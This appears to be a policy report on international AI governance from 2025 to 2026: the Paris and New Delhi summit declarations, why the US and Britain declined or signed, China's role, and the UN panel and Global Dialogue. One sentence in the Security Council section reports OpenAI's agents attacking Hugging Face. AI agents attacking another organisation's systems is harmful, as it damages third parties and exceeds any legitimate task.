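- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

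A group of founding members had already launched a platform to fund and share AI projects in the public interest. The participants also welcomed an observatory that would work with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The Paris declaration gave much less space to safety than the Bletchley Declaration had. The governments praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The text does not include the words "frontier" and "catastrophic", both prominent in the Bletchley Declaration, or mention the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on.

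The UN featured more prominently. The participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the General Assembly had outlined in the Global Digital Compact. They also called for a global reflection covering human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

China could accept all this without giving up much. The passages on human rights and transparency were no more binding than those in the Bletchley Declaration, and open models were to comply with each country's own framework. China also got things it had been asking for, including help for developing countries to build AI capacity and a central role for the UN. Dozens of states, including close American allies, endorsed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next milestones for following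 up their commitments. The reference to the conference was already in the text of 7 February, before Zhang arrived to promote it.

The published list has 60 names: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China is on it, as are Ukraine, Japan, South Korea and the Vatican. Climate Action gave 63 signatories and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, most likely because some governments added their names later, as New Zealand had done with the Bletchley Declaration. Xinhua wrote of more than 30 countries, but it was counting the leaders and senior representatives who attended.

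The United States and Britain were the only G7 members that did not sign the Paris declaration. Japan, which had reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley Park, signed a declaration alongside China for the second time. Nine of the eleven participants in the testing agreement that Britain had arranged without China endorsed the Paris declaration. Hallam (2025) noted in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that the hosts had secured China's signature but not those of Britain or the United States.

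Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had backed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Canadian list, though nobody seems to have treated their absence as a protest. There is more evidence about why Britain and the United States did not sign.

### Why Britain and the United States declined

Tom Wells, a spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, briefly explained why Britain had not signed. He said that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security and the challenge that AI poses to it. He objected to the declaration's content and did not complain about China's presence. Such a complaint would have been odd, since Britain had itself invited China to Bletchley Park.

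Newsday reported that Wells also said, "This is not about the U.S.," evidently in answer to people who suspected that Starmer had followed Trump's lead. The suspicion was reasonable, because the two governments declined the same text at the same time. But there is no public evidence that Washington asked London to decline, and the two governments disagreed about safety. Britain wanted the declaration to say more about the dangers of AI, while Vance had told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about safety.

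The United States does not appear to have published its reasons for not signing, so they have to be inferred from the speech and the declaration. Worldcrunch's analyst thought that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" did not fit the Trump administration's vocabulary, and that the deeper problem was its worldview. The text supports this reading. Trump had just withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, and the declaration sought to make AI sustainable for the planet. His administration was in dispute with parts of the UN, and the declaration called for two new UN processes on AI. The goal of avoiding market concentration would also have conflicted with the administration's desire for American companies to dominate.

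China could still have been a further reason the United States didn't sign. US officials may have disliked appearing on a list with China, or endorsing a conference in Shanghai, without saying so. The United States had accepted China's presence at Bletchley Park, but Joe Biden was president then, so that doesn't rule out this motive. Vance's speech was hostile enough to China to make it believable.

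China's participation isn't needed to explain the US refusal to sign. If France had left China out and kept the same text, the declaration would still have promised sustainability, gender equality and a UN dialogue, and Vance's complaint about regulation would still have applied. His warning about theft, surveillance and dependence on authoritarian suppliers was about dealing with particular states, so it would have applied even if France had rewritten the text around innovation and light regulation. The refusal therefore looks mainly like an objection to the declaration's content, with some dislike of international governance behind it.

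If Seux's account is accurate and Vance left over praise of trade and the UN, the walkout is tied at least as much to the refusal to sign the declaration as to the warning about China. He would have been reacting to a defence of the international system that his government was then pulling away from. Only the other version, in which he left before Zhang had said anything, points clearly to an objection to China itself, and that version has no named source.

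### After the summit

France tried to limit the damage by playing down the value of the declaration, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. The outcome was convenient for China, which had signed the same text as most of Europe while the United States had not. Three days later, Cao (2025) wrote in *China pursues AI to benefit all*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, that the American absence gave Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". Wu had promoted the same initiative in 2023, but the United States was part of that year's agreement, so China could not draw the same contrast.

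Dario Amodei criticised the summit for nearly the opposite reason to Vance's. In a statement Anthropic published as the summit closed, he called it a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the security risks of advanced AI, the economic upheaval he expected, and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries. His view of the security risks was close to Britain's, but his view of authoritarian countries was close to Vance's, and both men wanted tighter control of the chip supply. Britain might have supported a declaration that followed his advice, but China could hardly have endorsed a text about keeping countries like itself behind.

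## The New Delhi summit of 2026: a search for a text both powers would sign

India co-chaired the Paris summit with France and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. China had endorsed the Paris declaration, while the United States and Britain had declined. All three endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed its signatories to much less than the Paris one had.

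### India's invitation to China

India had its own reasons to be wary of China. Soldiers from the two countries had fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, and *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) still called China India's strategic adversary. Even so, India formally invited China, as every earlier host had done. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, confirmed the invitation in December 2025 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*, 2025).

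Relations between India and China were also improving. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had visited China the previous August, and India's consul general in Shanghai saw "growing positive momentum" in China's decision to attend, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. The Indian embassy in Beijing got in touch to arrange visas for the delegation, according to a consultant cited in IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties*.

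India's caution shows in its choice of partners for practical cooperation. During the summit it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). In November it signed another Pax Silica text with the United States and eight other countries, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed in the context of competition with China. India was therefore willing to discuss AI with China but preferred to build its supply chains with China's rivals. A Chinese expert had predicted something like this in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025).

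### The two delegations

China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. He held the same rank as Wu Zhaohui, who went to Bletchley Park, but ranked well below Zhang Guoqing, who went to Paris. At the plenary on 19 February, Chen presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and called on countries to carry out a UN resolution on building AI capacity, according to I-AIIG (2026), the AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, had joined several rounds of preparatory consultations and made recommendations on the final documents, so China had some input into the drafting.

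Few other Chinese participants came. One person at the summit described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The simplest explanation is that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. DGA Group saw the low turnout as a sign of a geopolitical divide, and thought it odd that Chinese companies stayed away when their open-source models appeal to many developing countries. The lack of a Chinese pavilion is weak evidence of a snub, because the Indian government's list of country pavilions, in the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), includes neither China nor the United States. One Chinese product did make the news, when the organisers evicted an Indian university from the exhibition for passing off a Chinese robot dog as an Indian innovation.

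The American delegation was more visible but also lacked a leader of Vance's rank. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led a group that included under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). At least 20 heads of state and government attended, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), but Trump and Xi did not.

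Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February, the day before India published the declaration. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the other governments. In the speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that governance "must be local". He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums kept up an atmosphere of fear, and that "obsessions, such as climate or equity" became excuses for bureaucracy. He also thought a focus on safety and "speculative risks" shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Instead of common rules, he offered them American technology, with loans and volunteers to help install it. In his view, a country gains sovereignty over AI by owning and using the best systems available, whoever made them.

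He never named China but was plainly referring to it. He called the United States the only AI superpower "willing and able" to empower its partners, and said that American models came without "embedded political orthodoxies". He added that when competitor nations claimed breakthroughs, American companies recognised the signs of their own innovation, presumably a reference to distillation. Like Vance in Paris, he was warning customers about a rival supplier, but he did not complain that India had invited China.

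### Who endorsed the declaration, and when

The drafters had settled the wording well before the summit. On 10 February EU governments received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Apart from corrections to grammar and spelling, it is almost identical to the final text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). So when Kratsios rejected global governance, he presumably knew that his government could endorse the declaration without contradicting him.

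The declaration is dated 19 February, but collecting the signatures took longer. On the 20th Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, expected at least 70 signatories and said he would publish the text and the list the next day, Perrigo reported. By then the Indian government counted 88 endorsers: 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 names, 90 of them states.

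Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) reported that the United States and China were both on the list of 21 February, so neither was a late addition. It is unclear whether either was among the 70 that Vaishnaw expected the day before.

The United States endorsed the text alongside China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, so it evidently did not refuse on principle to appear beside authoritarian states. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia are new since the Paris list, and South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand are no longer on it. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, is also absent, although the list doesn't show whether India invited it.

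### The Paris and New Delhi texts compared

The table sets the New Delhi declaration beside the Paris statement, in the version with its signatories.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits; a promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information | No "safety" or "risk"; recognition that security is important, with industry-led voluntary measures |
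| Governance | A renewed commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | No "governance" and no mention of the UN; a promise to foster "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Sustainability | A priority to make AI sustainable for people and the planet; an observatory on AI's energy use | Energy-efficient systems; voluntary principles and a handbook |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title and the priorities; gender equality and linguistic diversity | No "inclusive"; affordable access to AI for all countries and "all sections of society" |
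| Rights and ethics | Human rights law, ethics, transparency, consumer protection | None of these |
| Work | Observatories on jobs; working conditions and social dialogue | Skills and retraining; voluntary principles and a handbook |
| Follow-up | Named meetings, including the World AI Conference in Shanghai | No named meetings |

The New Delhi section on trusted AI kept two of the seven qualities that governments had listed for AI in Paris, "secure" and "trustworthy", and added "robust". DGA Group reported that an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. It also reported that some provisions appeared to have softened under outside pressure, but did not say whose. The draft of 10 February already used the new name, so the change came before any leader reached New Delhi.

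The text on helping poorer countries survived best. The governments recognised that countries need affordable computing and internet access before they can use AI, and they supported open-source applications "where appropriate". Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) argued that India had put the question of who gets to take part in AI at all ahead of the earlier summits' concerns, without abandoning them.

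China endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, while the same American administration declined the first and accepted the second. The main change was in the wording, and the dropped passages, on the UN, sustainability and gender equality, were among those Washington was most likely to dislike. The American refusal in Paris therefore fits an objection to the content, reinforced by opposition to international governance, much better than an objection to China's presence.

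The New Delhi summit is an imperfect test because the host changed too. The United States wanted India as a partner in Pax Silica and a market for American AI, and may have signed partly to please Modi. China's small delegation also left the Americans with less reason to feel they were giving Beijing a platform.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. In Paris its spokesman complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and said too little about national security. The New Delhi text has nothing on governance. It says more than the Paris statement about the security of AI systems but does not mention national security. Perhaps British officials thought that a text that did not try to govern AI did not need to be clear about governance. But Britain has now made the same choice as the United States at two summits in a row, which makes the suspicion that it follows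 the American lead more plausible, though still unproven.

### What the signatures committed them to

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short document but only once in the Paris statement, where it describes promises made at earlier summits. The governments "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that they exist without promising to support them. They do promise to work on a shared understanding and to remain committed to their "shared aspirations", but they set no deadlines and create no duty to report.

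The initiatives are modest. The network of institutions using AI for science is virtual and runs on a digital platform, according to a factsheet in *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The Trusted AI Commons had not yet launched publicly when DGA Group wrote its report later that month.

The text omitted language that each power disliked. The Americans no longer had to endorse a UN process or a passage on the planet. China no longer had to endorse human rights and transparency, but it also lost the references to the UN and to its Shanghai conference that it had obtained in Paris. China kept the support for developing countries and gained the phrase about national sovereignty, which also suits Kratsios's argument. The Europeans arguably gave up the most, since much of the missing language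 was theirs. The EU reportedly withheld support for some initiatives that it thought duplicated the UN's work.

Governments could also read the declaration in opposite ways because it does not mention global AI governance. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as reaffirming its commitment to strengthening global AI governance.

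Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that the American endorsement might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, even while Washington opposes binding rules and new institutions. That is possible, but a government concedes little by endorsing a text with no obligations. Kratsios had just urged countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic", a description that largely fits this declaration.

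### Criticism and the hosts' reply

Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for rights, and said that AI in India contributes to mass surveillance. Isabella Wilkinson, of the London think tank Chatham House, told Perrigo that a global consensus on governing AI was a long way off, and that the main problem was giving countries and companies a reason to sit down together. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, said that frontier systems come almost entirely from the United States and, to a small extent, China, so nothing forces those two to listen to other countries.

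Companies also promised less than before. In Seoul, firms including China's Zhipu AI had agreed to set thresholds for severe risk. In New Delhi, firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, according to DGA Group. It also found that catastrophic risks came up often at side events but hardly at all in the leaders' public discussions.

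Vaishnaw rejected the charge that the hosts had neglected safety. "Safety and trust are at the centre," he told reporters, according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. The declaration's section on secure and trusted AI covers security and reliability, but the governments named none of the dangers they had listed at Bletchley Park. Vaishnaw's stronger argument was that so many countries had endorsed Modi's vision of spreading AI's benefits. Some participants also valued that vision. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the summit's emphasis on welfare and happiness and doubted that a Western host would have chosen it.

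Chinese commentators were less impressed, according to ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026). One called it a "giant tech carnival".

### Geneva in 2027

The Swiss, who will host the next summit in June 2027, have announced their themes but do not seem to have said anything specific about China. They will probably invite China, since every host so far has done so and Switzerland, like China, endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts.

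Agreeing on the wording will probably be harder than agreeing on the guest list. One of the two Swiss themes is the trustworthy and safe use of AI, so the drafters will have to decide whether to restore the safety language that India left out. Washington may be readier to accept that language than it was in February 2026, because in September it agreed to talk to Beijing about AI and to set up an incident channel. But those arrangements are bilateral, and Kratsios objected to multilateral rules.

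## The United Nations: a scientific panel, a global dialogue and American opposition

The United States let the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance go ahead in August 2025, when the General Assembly approved it and a scientific panel without a vote. By February 2026 Kratsios was criticizing the Dialogue in New Delhi, and the United States was voting against the panel's members. Its stated reasons for the vote were mainly about the UN itself, but it also complained of authoritarian influence.

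### Consensus, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted the American one, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems, on 21 March. Days earlier the State Department had briefed diplomats from 90 countries on AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke at the briefing, according to the American digital-rights group CDT, whose chief executive also spoke. The Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution on 1 July. It dealt with capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping poorer countries get the computing power, skills and infrastructure they lack. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which is hard to reconcile with American export controls on chips.

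Even so, the United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, as China had co-sponsored the American one, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. These resolutions are recommendations, so neither government took on a legal duty by backing the other's.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the panel and the Dialogue to a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. On 22 September that year, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology that called for both. Spain and Costa Rica then led almost a year of negotiation over how the panel and the Dialogue would work.

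The Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demands, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The same account includes no American remark on the AI text.

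At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. But it let the AI resolution pass, even though the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, had opposed any AI governance frameworks drawn up by international bodies. The delegation may have thought the resolution too weak to be worth opposing, but nobody in Washington seems to have explained the decision.

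### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general publishes an open call with criteria and recommends 40 candidates, whom the Assembly then appoints. Governments may nominate candidates, but the secretary-general need only give their nominations "due consideration". Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

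The panel's main job is to write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research. The Assembly asked for the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger and assess possible responses but should not tell governments which to adopt. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who may brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

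The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. The subjects include safety, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and whether different countries' rules can work together. Two co-chairs summarize each meeting, and the participants do not negotiate a declaration. The Assembly excluded military AI from the remits of both the panel and the Dialogue.

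Therefore, neither body can make rules, inspect companies or penalise states. The Assembly also gave them little money. The UN Secretariat must support them within existing resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The common understandings could take the process beyond discussion, so they would most worry a government that feared a gradual move to regulation.

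### The United States turns against the process

American opposition became public on 24 September 2025, when the United States criticised international control of AI at a Security Council debate chaired by South Korea. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York the next day. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes that month's meetings as part of a major UN effort to assess AI and consider curbs on it.

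Trump's own position that week was softer than his delegation's. He hoped that the UN could "play a constructive role" in a project to use AI to check for biological weapons. The State Department told NBC News, in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, that it would advocate international approaches to AI governance that promoted innovation, reflected American values and countered "authoritarian influence". The department thus accepted international governance on those conditions, whereas Kratsios rejected it entirely five months later.

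The Assembly took up the appointment of the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. The Assembly often approves appointments without a vote, and did so that afternoon for two members of a UN inspection unit, one of them American. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI panel.

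The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

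Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, gave three reasons for American opposition. First, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Second, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), she refused to cede authority to organisations that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She said those regimes wanted to impose "controlled surveillance societies". Third, she said the selection had not been transparent.

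She does not seem to have named China, but few listeners could have missed that she meant it. The UN's summary of her speech includes her complaint about overreach but omits the one about authoritarian regimes.

The first reason, that the UN has no business with AI, would apply whichever forty people Guterres had chosen for the panel. The second is a broader objection to China's presence, directed at Beijing's influence in the UN rather than at any particular seat. The remedy she offered, "like-minded nations working together", would address both.

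In her speech, she objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might imply that Washington would accept a different panel, but she did not describe one. She also said that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate", although the Assembly had expressly told the panel not to prescribe anything.

The panel's membership is weak evidence of Chinese control. China and the United States each have two of the 40 members, the maximum. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Two members could hardly write the report by themselves, although a sceptic could fairly say that serving "in a personal capacity" means less for a scholar at a Chinese state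 institution than for a professor in Minnesota.

Ukraine supported the panel and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but it objected to one nominee, Andrei Neznamov, an AI regulation expert put forward by Russia. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and therefore a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list of 40 as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him alone, and it abstained.

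Neither the UN nor the Associated Press reported an explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Paraguay is one of the few countries that recognise Taiwan instead of Beijing, and it is on good terms with the Trump administration. Either fact may have influenced its decision, but this is speculation.

American allies shared some of Washington's concern about how the panel would work, but they thought clear procedures could address it. Britain voted for the panel and urged its members to publish their working procedures, including how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and other countries including Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel, called on the members to protect their independence.

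Later that month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, so Chinese support alone did not lead it to reject a text. The declaration created no new UN body, whereas the panel was a standing institution that could become the accepted authority on AI's risks. That difference explains the two American decisions better than China's presence does.

### The first Global Dialogue

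The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit. More than 170 countries and 4,200 participants attended, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time (quoted in IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026).

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, called for the UN to be the "main channel" and for capacity-building to be the focus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He presented China as a pioneer in capacity-building. He also defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides. This was probably a reply to the United States, although Xinhua's report does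 not mention the country. Vance and Kratsios had both warned other governments against relying on Chinese technology, and such pressure would violate sovereignty as Jia defined it.

The United States also attended, despite having voted against the panel and condemned the Dialogue. It sent working-level officials, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Katy Strickland, speaking for the United States, described AI as a transformative new industry whose benefits depended on wide adoption, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). Washington had taken the same message to Paris and New Delhi. A month earlier, a State Department official had acknowledged some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

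Middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the two AI leaders, mostly welcomed the meeting. Speaking for the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission noted that all UN members were meeting for the first time specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Germany presented a new centre meant to support a uniform, risk-based framework across the EU. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. Guterres spoke of a global governance mechanism and a future agreement.

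Such talk gives Washington some grounds for its suspicion, because the Assembly set up a forum for discussion and several of the people running it want more than discussion.

The participants did not agree on a text, because the format doesn't provide for one. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue "has called for" such a system, but only individual speakers had done so. The panel presented its first report at the Dialogue, which its 40 members had written in three months. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the international report that governments welcomed at Bletchley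 Park, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Brookings reading list for that summer includes an article in which five researchers argue that the report does not establish the panel's independence, so doubts about the panel are not only American.

The organisers had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Brookings reported a similar contrast from a meeting of AI policy specialists it convened on 23 July. Several of them saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, and thought the panel's report had usefully extended the UN's attention to safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract.

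### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023. At its first meeting on the subject, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. France called another meeting on 23 September 2026, during the annual gathering of world leaders, and invited company executives to speak. As permanent members, the United States and China can veto the Council's resolutions, so neither can be outvoted there as the United States was in the General Assembly.

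Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He did not ask for a general regulator. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco.

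Clément Delangue's company, Hugging Face, hosts AI models and had been attacked by OpenAI's agents that summer. He said his staff had defended it with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. His account is awkward for both governments' positions. It makes Washington's warnings about Chinese suppliers look less persuasive, but the same lack of restrictions would also help an attacker.

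Speaking for the United States, Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and urged the Council to share best practices instead of building a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said that America was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

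Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked countries to give development and security equal importance. Britain and France were closer to China than to the United States on the need for rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI.

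Kratsios's alternative is close to what the Assembly had created. The Assembly set up the Dialogue partly to "share best practices and lessons learned", and the Dialogue's mandate includes building countries' own capacity. If the United States objected only to regulation, it could have supported the Dialogue on those terms and opposed any attempt to go beyond them. It seems to distrust the UN as well, which fits the Trump administration's withdrawal from several other international bodies.

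The next day Trump received Xi at the White House, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI directly. Beijing could accept both the UN process and bilateral talks, but Washington wanted only a channel in which no third country had a say.

### Why China prefers the UN

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Group of 77, founded in 1964, now has more than 130 members, well over half the Assembly. China does not consider itself a formal member but aligns itself with the bloc, which speaks as the "Group of 77 and China". China and the bloc make similar requests on AI. In August 2025 and again in February 2026, the bloc called for the full or fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping AI governance, and after the February vote China urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". China has no comparable bloc behind it in the G7 or at summits it attends as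 a guest.

Beijing argues that a few rich countries should not write the rules for a technology that affects everyone. The UN's organisers similarly say that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most existing frameworks and that those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. China can add that its help leaves recipients free to choose their suppliers. Many governments evidently find this attractive, since they too ranked capacity-building first.

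Critics say China is using the UN to gain power. *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that China uses UN mechanisms to shift the international order towards its own model of state control. In this view, "sovereignty" is a euphemism for a government's freedom to control data and speech at home, and China poses as the voice of the Global South to win votes for that freedom. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) does not support that charge, but it says advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated in China and the United States. China is therefore asking, on behalf of poorer countries, for a share of resources it already has plenty of.

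The UN texts so far only partly support the critics. China got capacity-building and open models onto the Dialogue's list of subjects, but the list also includes human rights, transparency and human oversight that complies with international law, which a purely Chinese draft would probably have played down. China also gave up little, because the Dialogue cannot oblige it to change its censorship or surveillance. Such a weak forum suits a government that wants to appear cooperative, but it is a poor tool for imposing a governance model on others. China has since founded WAICO outside the UN, which seems inconsistent with Jia's call for the UN to be the main channel.

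American absence helps China here, whatever China's intentions. The participants at the Brookings meeting agreed that US engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of progress. When Washington sends junior officials or votes with only one other country, China can present itself as the responsible power with very little effort. Europeans who share American worries about Chinese influence then have to counter it without their strongest ally.

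### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and so far the Assembly has not authorised a third. The panel's members hold their seats until February 2029. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue, and the February vote suggests a majority of governments would agree.

The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could demand another vote and lose again. It has more influence over money, since the UN must run both bodies within existing resources and the Trump administration has cut funding for parts of the UN system. The consultations on "common understandings" will be harder for all governments, because they have agreed that AI should be discussed at the UN but haven't yet had to agree there on what to do about it.

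## Rival groupings: China's proposed organisation and the American-led coalitions

Neither China nor the United States can choose who takes part at the UN, but each has built groupings outside it on its own terms. China has founded WAICO. The United States has the Pax Silica coalition and a programme to export American AI, and it takes part in the older Hiroshima Process with the rest of the G7. Most of what the two sides have produced so far concerns training, trade and supply rather than competing systems of AI rules.

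### From Xi's initiative to the Shanghai agreement

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In this short statement of principles, China called for humans to keep control of AI and for governments to test and assess systems according to their level of risk. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious complaint about American policy. It also supported discussions within the UN about a new international body to govern AI.

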